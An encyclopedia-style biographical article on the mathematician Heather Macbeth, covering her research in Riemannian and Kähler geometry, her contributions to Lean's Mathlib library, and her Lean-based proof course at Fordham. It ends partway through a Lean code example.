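# Heather Macbeth: from differential geometry to formalized mathematics in Lean

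## Education, early posts and research in geometry

Heather Macbeth is a mathematician who trained in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces using calculus, and who now also works on formalizing mathematics. Formalizing mathematics means writing its definitions and proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. People write and check these proofs in a program called a proof assistant. A formal proof has to include all the small steps that an ordinary research paper leaves to the reader.

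Macbeth uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Lean users share a library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib. Its contributors build and review it, and its maintainers, including Macbeth, decide what enters it. Users write much of a Lean proof with tactics, which are small programs that build parts of the proof automatically. One tactic proves identities such as $(a+b)^2 = a^2+2ab+b^2$. Macbeth first used a proof assistant in 2019, nine years after a first research paper in graph theory and well into a career in geometry.

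### Education and posts

On the homepage *Heather Macbeth*, Macbeth gives these places and dates:

- University of Auckland, undergraduate, 2006–09
- Trinity College, Cambridge, Part III (a one-year master's-level course in mathematics), 2009–10
- Princeton University, graduate student under Gang Tian, 2010–15
- Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), C. L. E. Moore Instructor, a fixed-term post for recent doctorates, 2015–18
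- École Normale Supérieure, Paris, postdoctoral researcher, 2018–19
- Fordham University, New York, assistant professor, from 2019, before a move to Imperial College London.

At Cambridge Macbeth wrote an essay on the Arnold chord conjecture, under the supervision of the geometer Gabriel Paternain.

Macbeth's earliest publications, from 2010 and 2012, are in graph theory. Jana Šiagiová and Jozef Širáň co-wrote both, and Tomáš Vetrík co-wrote the earlier one. They concern the degree/diameter problem, which is to find the largest number of points a network can have if each point has at most $d$ neighbours and any two points are at most $k$ steps apart. Macbeth and her co-authors looked for large networks among Cayley graphs. A Cayley graph has one point for each element of a group, and *New results for the degree/diameter problem* defines its edges by joining $x$ to $xs$ for every $s$ in a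 chosen generating set.

According to *Improved upper bounds for the order of some classes of Abelian Cayley* (2015), the 2012 construction starts from a finite field $F$ with $p$ elements and uses the group $F^*\times F^+\times\mathbb{Z}_6$, giving each point $d = 4p-2$ neighbours. Any two points are at most two steps apart. The group has $6p(p-1) = \frac{3}{8}(d^2-4)$ elements. Any network with this degree and diameter has at most $d^2+1$ points.

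### Metrics, curvature and the search for a best metric

A smooth manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, so that calculus works on it. By itself it has no lengths or angles. A Riemannian metric, usually written $g$, gives the length of every direction vector at each point and the angle between any two vectors there. These determine distances and volumes. A round sphere and the surface of an egg are the same smooth manifold with different metrics.

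Curvature measures how far a metric is from flat. In higher dimensions the full curvature is complicated, so geometers often work with simpler quantities derived from it. The Ricci curvature $\mathrm{Ric}(g)$ gives a number for each direction at each point, which describes roughly how volume along that direction differs from volume in flat space. The scalar curvature $R(g)$ is a single number at each point, the sum of the Ricci curvatures in $n$ perpendicular directions. An Einstein metric, such as that of the round sphere, has the same Ricci curvature in all directions and at all points, so that $\mathrm{Ric}(g)=\lambda g$ for some constant $\lambda$.

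A Kähler metric is defined on a complex manifold, a space with complex numbers as local coordinates. It fits the complex structure so closely that, near each point, a single real-valued function, called the potential, determines the whole metric. *Kähler-Einstein metrics* (Székelyhidi, 2017) identifies the subject's starting point as Kähler's observation that the Einstein equations for such a metric reduce to one equation for one function, a complex Monge–Ampère equation.

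In *Kähler-Einstein Metrics on Algebraic Manifolds*, Macbeth's doctoral adviser, Tian, described the search for a distinguished metric on a manifold as one of the fundamental problems of differential geometry. On surfaces the problem has a classical answer, a metric of constant curvature. In higher dimensions Einstein metrics are natural candidates, but it can be very hard to tell whether a given manifold has one. Most of Macbeth's research in geometry relates to this problem in some way.

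In *Einstein metrics in projective geometry*, Čap, Gover and Macbeth (2012) assumed knowledge only of the paths of the geodesics, the straightest curves in the space, and not of lengths along them. Earlier mathematicians had found a linear differential equation whose non-degenerate solutions correspond to the metrics with those geodesics. In the general theory of such equations, certain solutions are called "normal", and Čap and colleagues proved that these are exactly the ones that give Einstein metrics. Gover and Macbeth also wrote a companion paper, *Detecting Einstein geodesics* (2012), on Einstein metrics in projective and conformal geometry.

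A preprint from the end of the Princeton years concerns existence. Macbeth (2014), in *Kähler-Einstein metrics and higher alpha-invariants*, looked for a practical test for Kähler–Einstein metrics on Fano manifolds, a class of compact complex manifolds with a form of positive curvature. A complete criterion, K-stability, was already available, but it is difficult to verify in practice. Macbeth's test uses numbers $\alpha_{m,k}(M)$, which measure how badly $k$ independent algebraic functions of a certain type on $M$ (strictly, sections of a line bundle) can vanish together. If $M$ has complex dimension $n$, and

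$$\alpha_{m,k}(M) > \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \alpha_{m,1}(M) > \frac{n}{n+1}-\epsilon$$

for a suitable $m$ and a computable $\epsilon$, then $M$ has a Kähler–Einstein metric. Tian had proved the case $k=2$. For larger $k$ the theorem depends on an extra hypothesis about eigenvalues, which Macbeth conjectured but did not prove. Macbeth also had no example of a manifold that passed the test and was not already known to have such a metric.

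### The Yamabe invariant

The conformal class of a metric $g$ consists of all the metrics obtained by multiplying $g$ by a positive function, which can change lengths but preserves angles. In *Conformal classes realizing the Yamabe invariant*, Macbeth (2014) studied the conformal classes that are best in a particular sense, and whether they must contain an Einstein metric. The paper appeared in *International Mathematics Research Notices* in 2019.

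The starting point is the total scalar curvature of a metric on a compact $n$-dimensional manifold $M$, for $n$ at least 3:

$$Q(g)=V^{-(n-2)/n}\int_M R(g)\,d\mathrm{Vol}_g,$$

where $V$ is the total volume of $M$ in the metric $g$. The power of $V$ cancels the effect of enlarging or shrinking the whole manifold. Einstein metrics are the critical points of $Q$. One cannot find them simply by minimizing or maximizing, because over all metrics $Q$ takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Geometers therefore minimize within each conformal class $c$, which gives the Yamabe constant of the class, and then look for the highest of these minima, which gives the Yamabe invariant of the manifold:

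$$I(c)=\min_{g\in c}Q(g), \qquad Y(M)=\sup_{c} I(c).$$

In 1984, Richard Schoen completed the proof that each class has a minimum. The metrics that reach it, called Yamabe metrics, have constant scalar curvature. The supremum is finite because Thierry Aubin had shown that no class has a larger Yamabe constant than the round sphere, but there may be no class that reaches it. *A Conformally Invariant Classification Theorem in Four Dimensions* (Chen and Zhu, 2012) treats $Y(M)$ as a higher-dimensional counterpart of the Euler characteristic, the number that classifies surfaces.

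Macbeth described it as an open problem whether a class $c$ that reaches $Y(M)$ always contains an Einstein metric. The examples suggest that it does, since on spheres, on manifolds with flat metrics and on the complex projective plane, the class of an Einstein metric reaches the invariant. On other manifolds, such as the product of a circle and a sphere, either no class reaches it or the matter is unclear. If the answer is yes in general, geometers might be able to find new Einstein metrics by maximizing $I$.

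Macbeth's theorem is a constraint on any class that reaches the invariant. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of Yamabe metrics of volume 1 in $c$. Then there is a positive measure $\mu$ on $\mathcal{F}$, in effect a way of giving weights to these metrics, such that

$$0=\int_{\mathcal{F}}\left(\mathrm{Ric}(g)-\tfrac1n R(g)\,g\right)|d\mathrm{Vol}_g|^{1-2/n}\,d\mu(g).$$

The expression in brackets is zero exactly when $g$ is an Einstein metric. So the Yamabe metrics in $c$ may each fail to be Einstein, but a weighted average of their bracketed expressions must be zero. If the class has only one Yamabe metric up to scale, its expression must be zero and the metric is Einstein, which geometers already knew. Michael Anderson had shown in 2005 that there cannot be exactly two. With three or more, the theorem constrains the metrics but does not determine whether the class contains an Einstein metric.

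$I$ can be pictured as the lower edge of a large family of graphs. At the highest point of this edge, the slopes of the graphs that meet there must balance, or else some direction would lead upwards on all of them at once. Macbeth made this precise by showing that, for every direction in which one might deform the class $c$, there is a Yamabe metric in $c$ for which $Q$ does not increase, to first order. The proof uses a compactness result. When conformal classes converge to $c$, a subsequence of their Yamabe metrics converges to a Yamabe metric of $c$, except in the case of the round sphere, which Macbeth handled separately. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a general result on separating convex sets, then shows that zero lies in the closed convex hull of the bracketed expressions, so weighted averages of them come as close to zero as one likes. A standard theorem then gives the measure $\mu$. Ailana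 Fraser and Schoen had used a very similar argument for a different problem, and Macbeth credited them for it.

An earlier version of the paper had a stronger but incorrect main theorem. Macbeth had argued that the convex hull is automatically closed, which would have allowed a finite sum in place of the integral in every case. This does not follow in infinite dimensions. After Georgios Moschidis pointed out the error, Macbeth corrected the theorem and explained the mistake in a remark, adding that it was not known whether the hull must be closed.

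### Steady Ricci solitons

While at MIT, Macbeth spent part of spring 2016 at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, as did the French geometer Olivier Biquard. Their joint work from that stay is about the Ricci flow, which changes a metric over time according to its curvature, $\partial g/\partial t=-2\,\mathrm{Ric}(g)$. The flow tends to smooth a metric, somewhat as heat spreads through a metal bar, but it can also break down at a singularity. Geometers try to understand a singularity by magnifying it and looking for a model shape.

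Steady Ricci solitons are among these models. The flow moves such a metric along the manifold without changing its shape. In terms of a metric $g$ and a vector field $X$, the condition is

$$\mathrm{Ric}(g)+\tfrac12\mathcal{L}_Xg=0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Xg$ is the rate at which $g$ changes when one carries it along $X$. If $X$ is zero, the metric is Ricci-flat, meaning that its Ricci curvature vanishes. Any other steady soliton must live on a non-compact manifold. The simplest is Richard Hamilton's cigar, the plane with the metric $(dx^2+dy^2)/(1+x^2+y^2)$, which looks like a long half-cylinder with a rounded end. Huai-Dong Cao found analogues on $\mathbb{C}^n$. These examples are so symmetric that the problem reduces to an ordinary differential equation, and Biquard and Macbeth (2017), in *Steady Kähler-Ricci solitons on crepant resolutions of finite quotients of $\mathbb{C}^n$*, believed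 that the same was true of every example then known. They set out to construct solitons without that much symmetry.

Their spaces come from $\mathbb{C}^n$ and a finite group $G$ of rotations (a subgroup of $SU(n)$) that leaves only the origin fixed. Treating points as the same when $G$ carries one to another gives the quotient $\mathbb{C}^n/G$. It is smooth except at the origin, where it has a sharp point like the tip of a cone. A resolution replaces the tip with a compact piece to make the space smooth everywhere. For $n=2$ and $G=\{1,-1\}$, this piece is a sphere. A resolution is crepant if the complex volume form of $\mathbb{C}^n$ extends over the new piece without zeros. The construction also requires the scaling of $\mathbb{C}^n$ to extend to the resolution.

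Two known metrics serve as raw material. Dominic Joyce had constructed Ricci-flat Kähler metrics on these resolutions, which become nearly flat far from the centre. Cao's soliton also makes sense on $\mathbb{C}^n/G$, where it is nearly flat close to the tip. Biquard and Macbeth joined the two where both are nearly flat:

1. **Shrink and glue.** They scaled Joyce's metric down by a small factor $\epsilon$ and put it in place of the tip of Cao's soliton. Between radius $r_\epsilon$ and $2r_\epsilon$ they blended the two potentials. At radius $r$, Cao's potential differs from the flat one by about $r^4$ and the scaled Joyce potential by about $\epsilon^{2n}r^{2-2n}$. These errors are of equal size when $r_\epsilon=\epsilon^{n/(n+1)}$, and that is where they glued.

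2. **Reduce to one equation.** The glued metric $\omega_\epsilon$ is almost a soliton. They looked for an exact one of the form $\omega_\epsilon+\frac{i}{2}\partial\bar\partial\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a small unknown function. The soliton condition then follows from a single Monge–Ampère equation,
$$\frac{(\omega_\epsilon+\frac{i}{2}\partial\bar\partial\Psi)^n}{\omega_\epsilon^n}=e^{\frac14X\Psi+f_\epsilon},$$
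in which the known function $f_\epsilon$ records the error of the glued metric. It vanishes outside radius $2r_\epsilon$.

3. **Control the linear problem.** For small $\Psi$ the equation is close to a linear one. Biquard and Macbeth showed that one can solve this linear equation with bounds that do not get worse as $\epsilon$ shrinks. They argued by contradiction. If the bounds failed, one could magnify the functions that break them and obtain, in the limit, a non-zero solution on Cao's soliton, on Joyce's manifold or on the flat cone between them. They ruled out such a solution on all three.

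4. **Correct the error.** A quantitative form of the inverse function theorem gives an exact solution if the initial error is small enough. In the norms they used, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and $2n-2$, the error is at most of order $\epsilon^{(4+\gamma)n/(n+1)}$ and the theorem tolerates about $\epsilon^{\gamma+2}$. The error is the smaller of the two, for small $\epsilon$, exactly because $\gamma<2n-2$.

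The result is a family of steady Kähler–Ricci solitons in every complex dimension from 2 upwards, with infinitely many topological types in at least dimensions 2 and 3. Far from the centre, they approach Cao's soliton exponentially fast. Biquard and Macbeth also proved that two steady solitons with the same vector field are equal if their metrics differ by a potential that decays suitably at infinity.

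The gluing method works only when the new piece at the centre is small. Biquard and Macbeth conjectured that solitons exist for pieces of every size (that is, in every Kähler class), but thought that a proof would need new ideas because the standard estimates rely on compactness. They also suggested replacing $\mathbb{C}^n/G$ with more general Calabi–Yau cones. Work in that direction followed in *Steady gradient Kähler-Ricci solitons on crepant resolutions of Calabi-Yau cones* (2020). *Asymptotically cylindrical steady Kähler-Ricci solitons* (2021) added examples that look, far out, like quotients of the product of Hamilton's cigar and a compact Ricci-flat manifold.

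### Geometry after the turn to Lean

The *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* published the soliton paper in 2024, but the preprint dates from 2017, so the publication date is weak evidence that Macbeth was still doing geometry by then. A new preprint from February 2024, five years after Macbeth first used a proof assistant, is better evidence. *Sharp $L^2$ estimates for the drift heat equation on shrinking Ricci solitons* (Macbeth, 2024) studies solitons that shrink under the Ricci flow while keeping their shape. They satisfy $\mathrm{Ric}(g)+\mathrm{Hess}(f)=\frac12g$, where $\mathrm{Hess}(f)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of a function $f$ that grows like a quarter of the squared distance from a fixed point.

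The drift heat equation on such a space is the ordinary heat equation with an added current, $\partial v/\partial t=\Delta v-\langle\nabla f,\nabla v\rangle$. It encodes how heat spreads on the space as the space itself shrinks. A classical estimate limits the size of a solution when one measures it with the bell-shaped weight $e^{-f}$. Macbeth proved a bound with a weight that widens over time. If $v_0$ is the starting temperature and $v_t$ the temperature at time $t$, then

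$$\int_M v_t^2\,e^{-f/\gamma}\,d\mathrm{Vol}_g\;\le\; e^{nt/2}\int_M v_0^2\,e^{-f}\,d\mathrm{Vol}_g,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+e^t}{2}.$$

The wider weight gives control further from the centre. For smaller values of $\gamma$, a bound follows quickly from older results, but its constant is not controlled as $\gamma$ approaches $(1+e^t)/2$. Macbeth proved the estimate at that critical value and used explicit solutions on flat space to show that the factor $e^{nt/2}$ is best possible as $t$ grows. Translated back to the shrinking space, the estimate holds uniformly up to the moment of collapse.

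Macbeth did part of this work during visits to the University of Münster, and taught a differential geometry course at Fordham in spring 2022. Macbeth's homepage still lists Kähler geometry and geometric analysis as research interests, alongside formalization. But Macbeth now publishes mostly on formalization, which is the subject of five of the seven papers listed there from 2022 onwards.

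## Contributions to Mathlib in geometry, analysis and proof automation

Macbeth's first proof assistant was Coq. One weekend in 2019 Macbeth spent 12 hours a day on it, and later called it "totally addictive" in Quanta Magazine's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* (2020). By then Macbeth had switched to Lean.

Mathlib was then three years old and had almost nothing on complex analysis or differential equations. Macbeth told Quanta Magazine that any research mathematician could look at it and find 40 things missing. Anyone who filled a gap got comments from another contributor within a day, which Macbeth found immediately rewarding. The contributors wanted a single library whose parts all work together, and Macbeth thought this goal was worth a lot of time, even if Lean took decades to become a research tool.

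Macbeth reports on the homepage having written about 16,000 lines of Mathlib code and substantially rewritten several thousand more. Mathlib had 1.4 million lines and some 300 contributors in 2024, according to *Integrals Within Integrals* (van Doorn and Macbeth, 2024), so Macbeth's own lines make up about one per cent of it. Macbeth is also a maintainer and serves on the admin team for the project as a whole.

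Mathlib had 18,416 definitions and 38,315 theorems in October 2020. By July 2026 it had about seven times as many of each (133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems) and 772 contributors, as Yuan (2026) reports in *Formalization of Non-Archimedean Functional Analysis 1*. Line counts are only a rough measure of a person's contribution, because some contributions change definitions that much of the library depends on.

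### Semilinear maps

One such change concerned linear maps, the functions between vector spaces that respect addition and multiplication by scalars. Dupuis, Lewis and Macbeth (2022), in *Formalized functional analysis with semilinear maps*, replaced them in Mathlib with a more general notion. A semilinear map satisfies

$$f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y),\qquad f(cx)=\sigma(c)f(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a ring homomorphism, a function on the scalars that itself respects addition and multiplication. If $\sigma$ leaves every scalar unchanged, $f$ is an ordinary linear map. If the scalars are complex numbers and $\sigma$ is complex conjugation, which sends $a+bi$ to $a-bi$, then $f(cx)=\bar c f(x)$ and $f$ is conjugate-linear.

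Conjugate-linear maps are unavoidable in the theory of Hilbert spaces. A Hilbert space is a vector space, often infinite-dimensional, with an inner product $\langle v,w\rangle$ that gives lengths and angles, in which every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges. When the scalars are complex, the inner product satisfies $\langle cv,w\rangle=\bar c\langle v,w\rangle$. Each vector $v$ defines a function $\Phi(v)$ by $w\mapsto\langle v,w\rangle$. The Fréchet–Riesz theorem states that every continuous linear function from the space to its scalars is $\Phi(v)$ for exactly one $v$. On a real space $\Phi$ is linear, but on a complex space it is conjugate-linear, since $\Phi(cv)=\bar c\,\Phi(v)$. With only linear maps available, Mathlib's contributors had needed two separate constructions. Textbook authors usually treat the linear case and claim the other "by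 analogy", which a proof assistant does not accept as a proof.

Much of the library already depended on linear maps, so the change could have broken many proofs. Dupuis and colleagues therefore redefined the notation for linear maps to mean semilinear maps whose $\sigma$ is the identity. Most old proofs still worked, and the three could generalize theorems one at a time.

Composition was harder. If $f$ has the homomorphism $\sigma$ and $g$ has $\tau$, then $g$ after $f$ has $\tau\circ\sigma$. Two conjugate-linear maps should compose to a linear one, because conjugating a number twice returns the original number. But "conjugate twice" and "do nothing" are different expressions in Lean, so the composite and a linear map have different types, and Lean rejects an equation between them. Dupuis and colleagues therefore recorded facts of this kind in a form that Lean searches automatically, so users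 seldom have to supply them.

A patch then combined the two Fréchet–Riesz constructions into one, adding 45 lines and removing 79. It used the proof that Mathlib already had for real spaces. The next addition was the adjoint of a continuous linear map $T$, which is the map $T^*$ with $\langle Tv,w\rangle=\langle v,T^*w\rangle$. Taking the adjoint is itself conjugate-linear, since $(cT)^*=\bar c\,T^*$.

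The most substantial result was the spectral theorem for compact self-adjoint operators. An operator $T$ is self-adjoint if $T^*=T$, and compact if it sends bounded sets to sets with compact closure. The theorem splits the space into perpendicular eigenspaces, on each of which $T$ multiplies by a number. The formal proof first shows that the eigenspaces are perpendicular and that $T$ maps the subspace perpendicular to all of them into itself. $T$ has no eigenvalue on this subspace, but every compact self-adjoint operator on a non-zero space has one, so this subspace is zero. Proving that an eigenvalue exists took about 700 lines and used the Rayleigh quotient $\langle Tv,v\rangle/\|v\|^2$, which reaches its extreme values at eigenvectors. Dupuis and colleagues knew of no other proof assistant with this theorem, or with any of these results in a form that covers both real and complex spaces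 at once.

They also wanted an example in which $\sigma$ is neither the identity nor conjugation, and found one in number theory, the isocrystal. This is a vector space over a certain field with an invertible semilinear map to itself, where $\sigma$ comes from raising to the $p$-th power for a prime $p$. They formalized the one-dimensional case of Dieudonné and Manin's theorem that every isocrystal over a suitable field is equivalent to one on a standard list. One lemma took 550 lines, and most of the remaining argument took about 100.

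The three estimated that the whole project had added 13,000 lines to Mathlib. Yuan lists the project's Hilbert-space theorems among the functional analysis available in Mathlib for new projects in 2026. Macbeth also formalized Fourier series, which represent periodic functions as sums of waves, and gave a talk on them in April 2022.

### Smooth vector bundles

Sébastien Gouëzel wrote Mathlib's definition of a smooth manifold, designing its 1,600 lines with 15 applications in mind. In an early contribution, the subject of a talk in January 2021, Macbeth showed that the sphere is a manifold in this sense. She later worked with Floris van Doorn on vector bundles.

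A vector bundle attaches a vector space to each point of a space $B$. The tangent bundle of a sphere, for example, attaches to each point the plane of vectors tangent to the sphere there. The total space $E$ consists of the vectors at all points. Over a small region of $B$ the bundle has a trivialization, which matches each vector with a pair $(b,v)$, where $b$ is a point of $B$ and $v$ belongs to a fixed vector space $F$. Where two trivializations overlap, a linear map of $F$, which can vary with $b$, converts one into the other.

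In October 2022 Macbeth (2022), in *Smooth vector bundles*, put the proposed definition to other users on Zulip, the forum where Lean's users discuss their work. A smooth vector bundle is a continuous one in which these conversions are smooth. Macbeth and van Doorn had designed the definition so that it would lead easily to a proof that $E$ is itself a smooth manifold. In Mathlib, a space is modelled on another space if it has charts, which match pieces of the one with pieces of the other. The proof combines two relations of this kind:

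1. The trivializations are charts that model $E$ on $B\times F$.
2. If $B$ is a manifold, it has charts that model it on some space $H$, such as $\mathbb{R}^m$.
3. Applying a trivialization and then a chart of $B$, while leaving $F$ alone, models $E$ on $H\times F$.

For the sphere, the trivializations model the tangent bundle on $S^2\times\mathbb{R}^2$, and charts model $S^2$ on $\mathbb{R}^2$. The total space therefore has charts in $\mathbb{R}^2\times\mathbb{R}^2$ and is four-dimensional. Changing from one chart of $E$ to another is smooth because it combines a change of charts on $B$, which is smooth since $B$ is a smooth manifold, with a change of trivialization, which is smooth by the new definition.

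To make this work in Lean, Macbeth and van Doorn also had to replace Mathlib's definition of a fibre bundle, which is more general than a vector bundle because its fibres need not be vector spaces. The new definition includes a particular family of trivializations, where the old one required only that trivializations exist. Otherwise, Lean would have had to work out which scalars the bundle used before it could find the charts on $E$.

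Their second proposed change was to have users start with a family of fibres and assemble the total space from them. The old definition allowed any space with a suitable map to $B$ to be a fibre bundle, including the three-dimensional sphere $S^3$ over $S^2$, and the new one would lose this example. Johan Commelin, another contributor, thought that Mathlib should try to keep it. Gouëzel replied that the example had been the reason for the original definition, but that experience had changed his mind. Adding vector space structures to fibres had been "a nightmare" in the old setting and went smoothly in the new one. Macbeth compared the choice to direct sums of vector spaces, where contributors had first built a sum from separate spaces and only later treated the splitting of a given space.

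Van Doorn announced in March 2023 that the work was complete. In January 2025 a more general definition, for bundles with any chosen degree of differentiability, replaced the original, as Mathlib's documentation page *C^n vector bundles* records. The two-stage construction of charts has not changed.

### The Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality

Differential equations were one of the gaps in Mathlib in 2020. Van Doorn and Macbeth supplied one of the basic tools for them, an inequality that bounds the size of a function by the size of its derivative. It measures size by the norm $\|f\|_{L^p}=\left(\int|f|^p\right)^{1/p}$. Let $n\ge2$ be the dimension of the space, let $1\le p<n$ and let $p^*=np/(n-p)$. Then there is a constant $C$ such that

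$$\|u\|_{L^{p^*}}\le C\,\|Du\|_{L^p}$$

for every continuously differentiable function $u$ that is zero outside a bounded region. The constant does not depend on $u$ or on the size of the region.

The proof integrates over several variables, one after another and in different orders. On paper this causes no trouble. In Lean, $\mathbb{R}^{n+m}$ and $\mathbb{R}^n\times\mathbb{R}^m$ are different types, so every regrouping of the variables needs an explicit translation. Van Doorn and Macbeth avoided this with a device that they called the marginal construction, after the marginal distributions of probability theory. For a set $A$ of coordinates, $I_Af$ is the function obtained by integrating $f$ over the coordinates in $A$ and leaving the others alone. In three dimensions, for example,

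$$(I_{\{1,3\}}f)(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\iint f(s,x_2,t)\,ds\,dt.$$

The result does not depend on $x_1$ or $x_3$, but van Doorn and Macbeth still treat it as a function of all three variables, so that it never leaves the original space. Tonelli's theorem, which allows one to change the order of integration for non-negative functions, becomes

$$I_{A\cup B}f=I_A(I_Bf)$$

for sets $A$ and $B$ with no coordinate in common. Since $A\cup B$ and $B\cup A$ are the same set, the order does not matter. As a test, they used the device to re-prove a fact about volumes that was already in Mathlib, and the proof shrank from 34 lines to 15.

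For $p=1$, the argument for the inequality then runs as follows. Since $u$ vanishes far away, $|u(x)|$ is at most the integral of $\|Du\|$ along any line through $x$. Taking the lines parallel to the $n$ axes gives $n$ bounds. Raise each to the power $1/(n-1)$, multiply them and integrate. Writing $f=\|Du\|$, what remains to prove is

$$\int\prod_{i=1}^n\left(I_{\{i\}}f\right)^{1/(n-1)}\le\left(\int f\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

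In two dimensions this is easy, because one factor depends only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$, so the integral splits into a product. In higher dimensions the factors share variables, so one has to treat the variables one at a time, applying Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on the integral of a product) at each step. Van Doorn and Macbeth proved a slightly more general statement, which they named the grid-lines lemma. The case $p>1$ follows by applying the case $p=1$ to a power of $|u|$.

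Van Doorn and Macbeth looked for a full statement of this central step in the literature and did not find one. Louis Nirenberg's 1959 lectures treat three dimensions and leave the rest to the reader, and later authors describe the first integrations and then say that the rest continue in the same way. The marginal construction let them state exactly what holds for any set of variables, which a proof by induction needs, so the formalization also filled in a step that the published proofs had left out. It took about 3,500 lines, including groundwork on measures from 2021.

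Van Doorn and Macbeth also sketched how the inequality, together with the Fréchet–Riesz theorem, shows that Poisson's equation $-\Delta u=f$ has exactly one solution in a generalized sense. The argument does not use the equation's special symmetry, so it also covers many other equations.

### Tactics: positivity and field_simp

Macbeth has also written tactics. One, *positivity*, dates from 2022 and is joint work with Mario Carneiro. It proves that an expression is positive, non-negative or non-zero:

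```lean
example (x : ℝ) : 0 < x ^ 2 + 1 := by positivity
```

This line states that $x^2+1$ is positive for every real number $x$ and calls the tactic to prove it. The tactic works through the parts of the expression, using the facts that a square is never negative and 1 is positive to prove that the sum is positive. Few people would write this out on paper, but a formal proof needs this fact whenever it divides an inequality by $x^2+1$.

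The tactic *field_simp* clears denominators from an equation. It tries to put both sides over a common denominator, $A/D=B/D$, and then reduce the equation to $A=B$. For example, if $x$ and $y are nonzero, it in effect reduces $\frac1x+\frac1y=\frac{x+y}{xy}$ to $y+x=x+y$. It must first check that the denominators are nonzero, and *positivity* is one of the methods it tries for this.

By 2024 users had long complained that *field_simp* was slow. In *Rewriting field_simp*, a discussion that Rothgang (2024) opened, Macbeth asked for several improvements and gave a test case:

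$$\frac{a}{ab}-\frac1b=0\quad\text{if } a\neq0.$$

This holds even for $b=0$, because Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero. The old tactic made no progress on it without a proof that $b$ is not zero. It also ran Lean's general simplifier, *simp*, so it could change even expressions that contained no fractions, as Macbeth (2025) pointed out while rewriting the tactic with Arend Mellendijk and Michael Rothgang.

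The three put the new version up for review in August 2025. In *PR for new field_simp implementation* (Rothgang, 2025), Macbeth reported that one slow example from Mathlib had gone from 19,983 to 2,979 heartbeats, Lean's unit of computing effort. That is nearly a sevenfold improvement, but on a single example that had been troublesome before. The test case from 2024 now has a one-line proof in *A tactic for proving algebraic goals in a field*, Mathlib's documentation for the companion tactic *field*, which roughly runs *field_simp* and then proves the remaining identity.

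The rewrite also broke many existing proofs that had relied on the hidden use of *simp*. The three provided a version that runs inside *simp*, which repaired about 80 per cent of the broken proofs in Mathlib, and they fixed the rest individually. Macbeth still preferred to keep the two kinds of step separate because the resulting proofs are easier to read. The new tactic did not yet clear denominators from inequalities, a feature Macbeth had also requested in 2024, and it needed help with variable exponents, as in $(c/M)^n$.

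### The Oxford talk and later additions

On 5 May 2025 Macbeth gave a talk in Oxford on the state of formalization in differential and algebraic geometry. Macbeth (2025) wrote in the abstract that ten years of experiments had shown that systems such as Lean can express any definition or proof, however abstract or complicated, but that "comparatively little is possible yet in practice". Macbeth promised to explain the main obstacles but did not list them in the abstract.

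The vector bundle project suggests what some of them may be. It took five months to settle a definition that fills a paragraph in a textbook and add it to Mathlib. Even then, Gouëzel called the number of background assumptions in one example "both frightening and unavoidable". Van Doorn had shown that the linear maps between two smooth bundles form a smooth bundle, but he could not see how to do the same for semilinear maps, because the definition did not allow several fields of scalars at once.

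Definitions still take up much of the effort in differential geometry. By October 2025 Rothgang and Patrick Massot had proved that a Riemannian manifold has at most one Levi-Civita connection, the standard way of differentiating vector fields on it, and had nearly finished proving that it has one. Mathlib contained about 3,000 of their 7,000 lines of code. Geometers define curvature using this connection, so the theorems on Ricci curvature in Macbeth's own research depend on material that was still incomplete in Mathlib.

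*Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) takes the analysis further, covering theorems that show solutions of certain elliptic differential equations are continuous even when the coefficients are rough. The project includes about 20,000 lines on Sobolev spaces, the usual setting for such equations. Van Doorn and Macbeth had named formalizing these spaces as a goal, and the project uses their inequality directly. To bound a function on a ball, the proof subtracts the function's average, extends the result to the whole space, applies the inequality from Mathlib, and restricts back to the ball.

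## Teaching proof with Lean

Mathlib's tactics are mainly for people who already know how to write a proof, but Macbeth has also used Lean with students who were just starting to learn. Macbeth had taught on a course at MIT that combined real analysis with mathematical writing. In *Teaching Real Analysis with Lean*, Macbeth (2022) described later experiments with Lean as an optional supplement and discussed how to keep the formal part of a course close to the ordinary part.

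Macbeth then built Lean into a whole course, Fordham's MATH 2001 (Discrete Mathematics), which introduces students to proofs through topics such as logic, divisibility, sets and functions. She taught a version with Lean exercises in the spring and fall terms of 2023 and 2024.

### The course at Fordham

In slides from the first term, Macbeth (2023), in *A “calculation-heavy” introduction to proof, with support from Lean*, gave the class size as 20, with three students dropping out. Half the class were first-year students, and the typical student had taken Calculus I and II. Classes lasted 75 minutes, twice a week for 13 weeks, and usually went like this:

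- 25 minutes at the blackboard
- 5 minutes solving the same problems in Lean on a shared screen
- 20 minutes of work in Lean in pairs, while Macbeth went round the room
- 25 minutes at the blackboard again, perhaps on something more theoretical.

Students handed in almost every homework problem twice, in English and in Lean. Homework made up 25 per cent of the grade, and two oral examinations, in which students solved new Lean exercises while explaining their reasoning, made up 20 per cent. The other 55 per cent came from written examinations without Lean. With the English homework included, about two thirds of the grade depended on work on paper.

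### How the book works

Macbeth wrote 300 pages of lecture notes for the first term, which grew into *The Mechanics of Proof*, a draft textbook that is free online. A grant from Microsoft Research supported the writing. According to the book's preface, its main purpose is to teach people to read and write ordinary mathematical English, with Lean as a tool. The book has more than 200 solved problems, each in English and in Lean, and several hundred exercises. Readers need to know high school algebra very well but do not need calculus.

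The first example in *Proofs by calculation*, the opening chapter, is typical. Let $x$ and $y$ be rational numbers with $x-y=4$ and $xy=1$. Show that $(x+y)^2=20$. The solution on paper is a single chain of equalities:

$$(x+y)^2=(x-y)^2+4xy=4^2+4\cdot1=20.$$

The first step is pure algebra, since both sides expand to $x^2+2xy+y^2$. The second substitutes the two given facts, and the third is arithmetic. (No two rational numbers actually satisfy both conditions, because 20 is not the square of a rational number. The deduction is still valid, and it works in the same way for real numbers, where there are solutions.) In Lean, one can write the problem and its solution like this:

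```lean
example {x y : ℚ} (diff : x - y = 4) (prod : x * y = 1) :
    (x + y) ^ 2 = 20 :=
  calc
    -- rearrange
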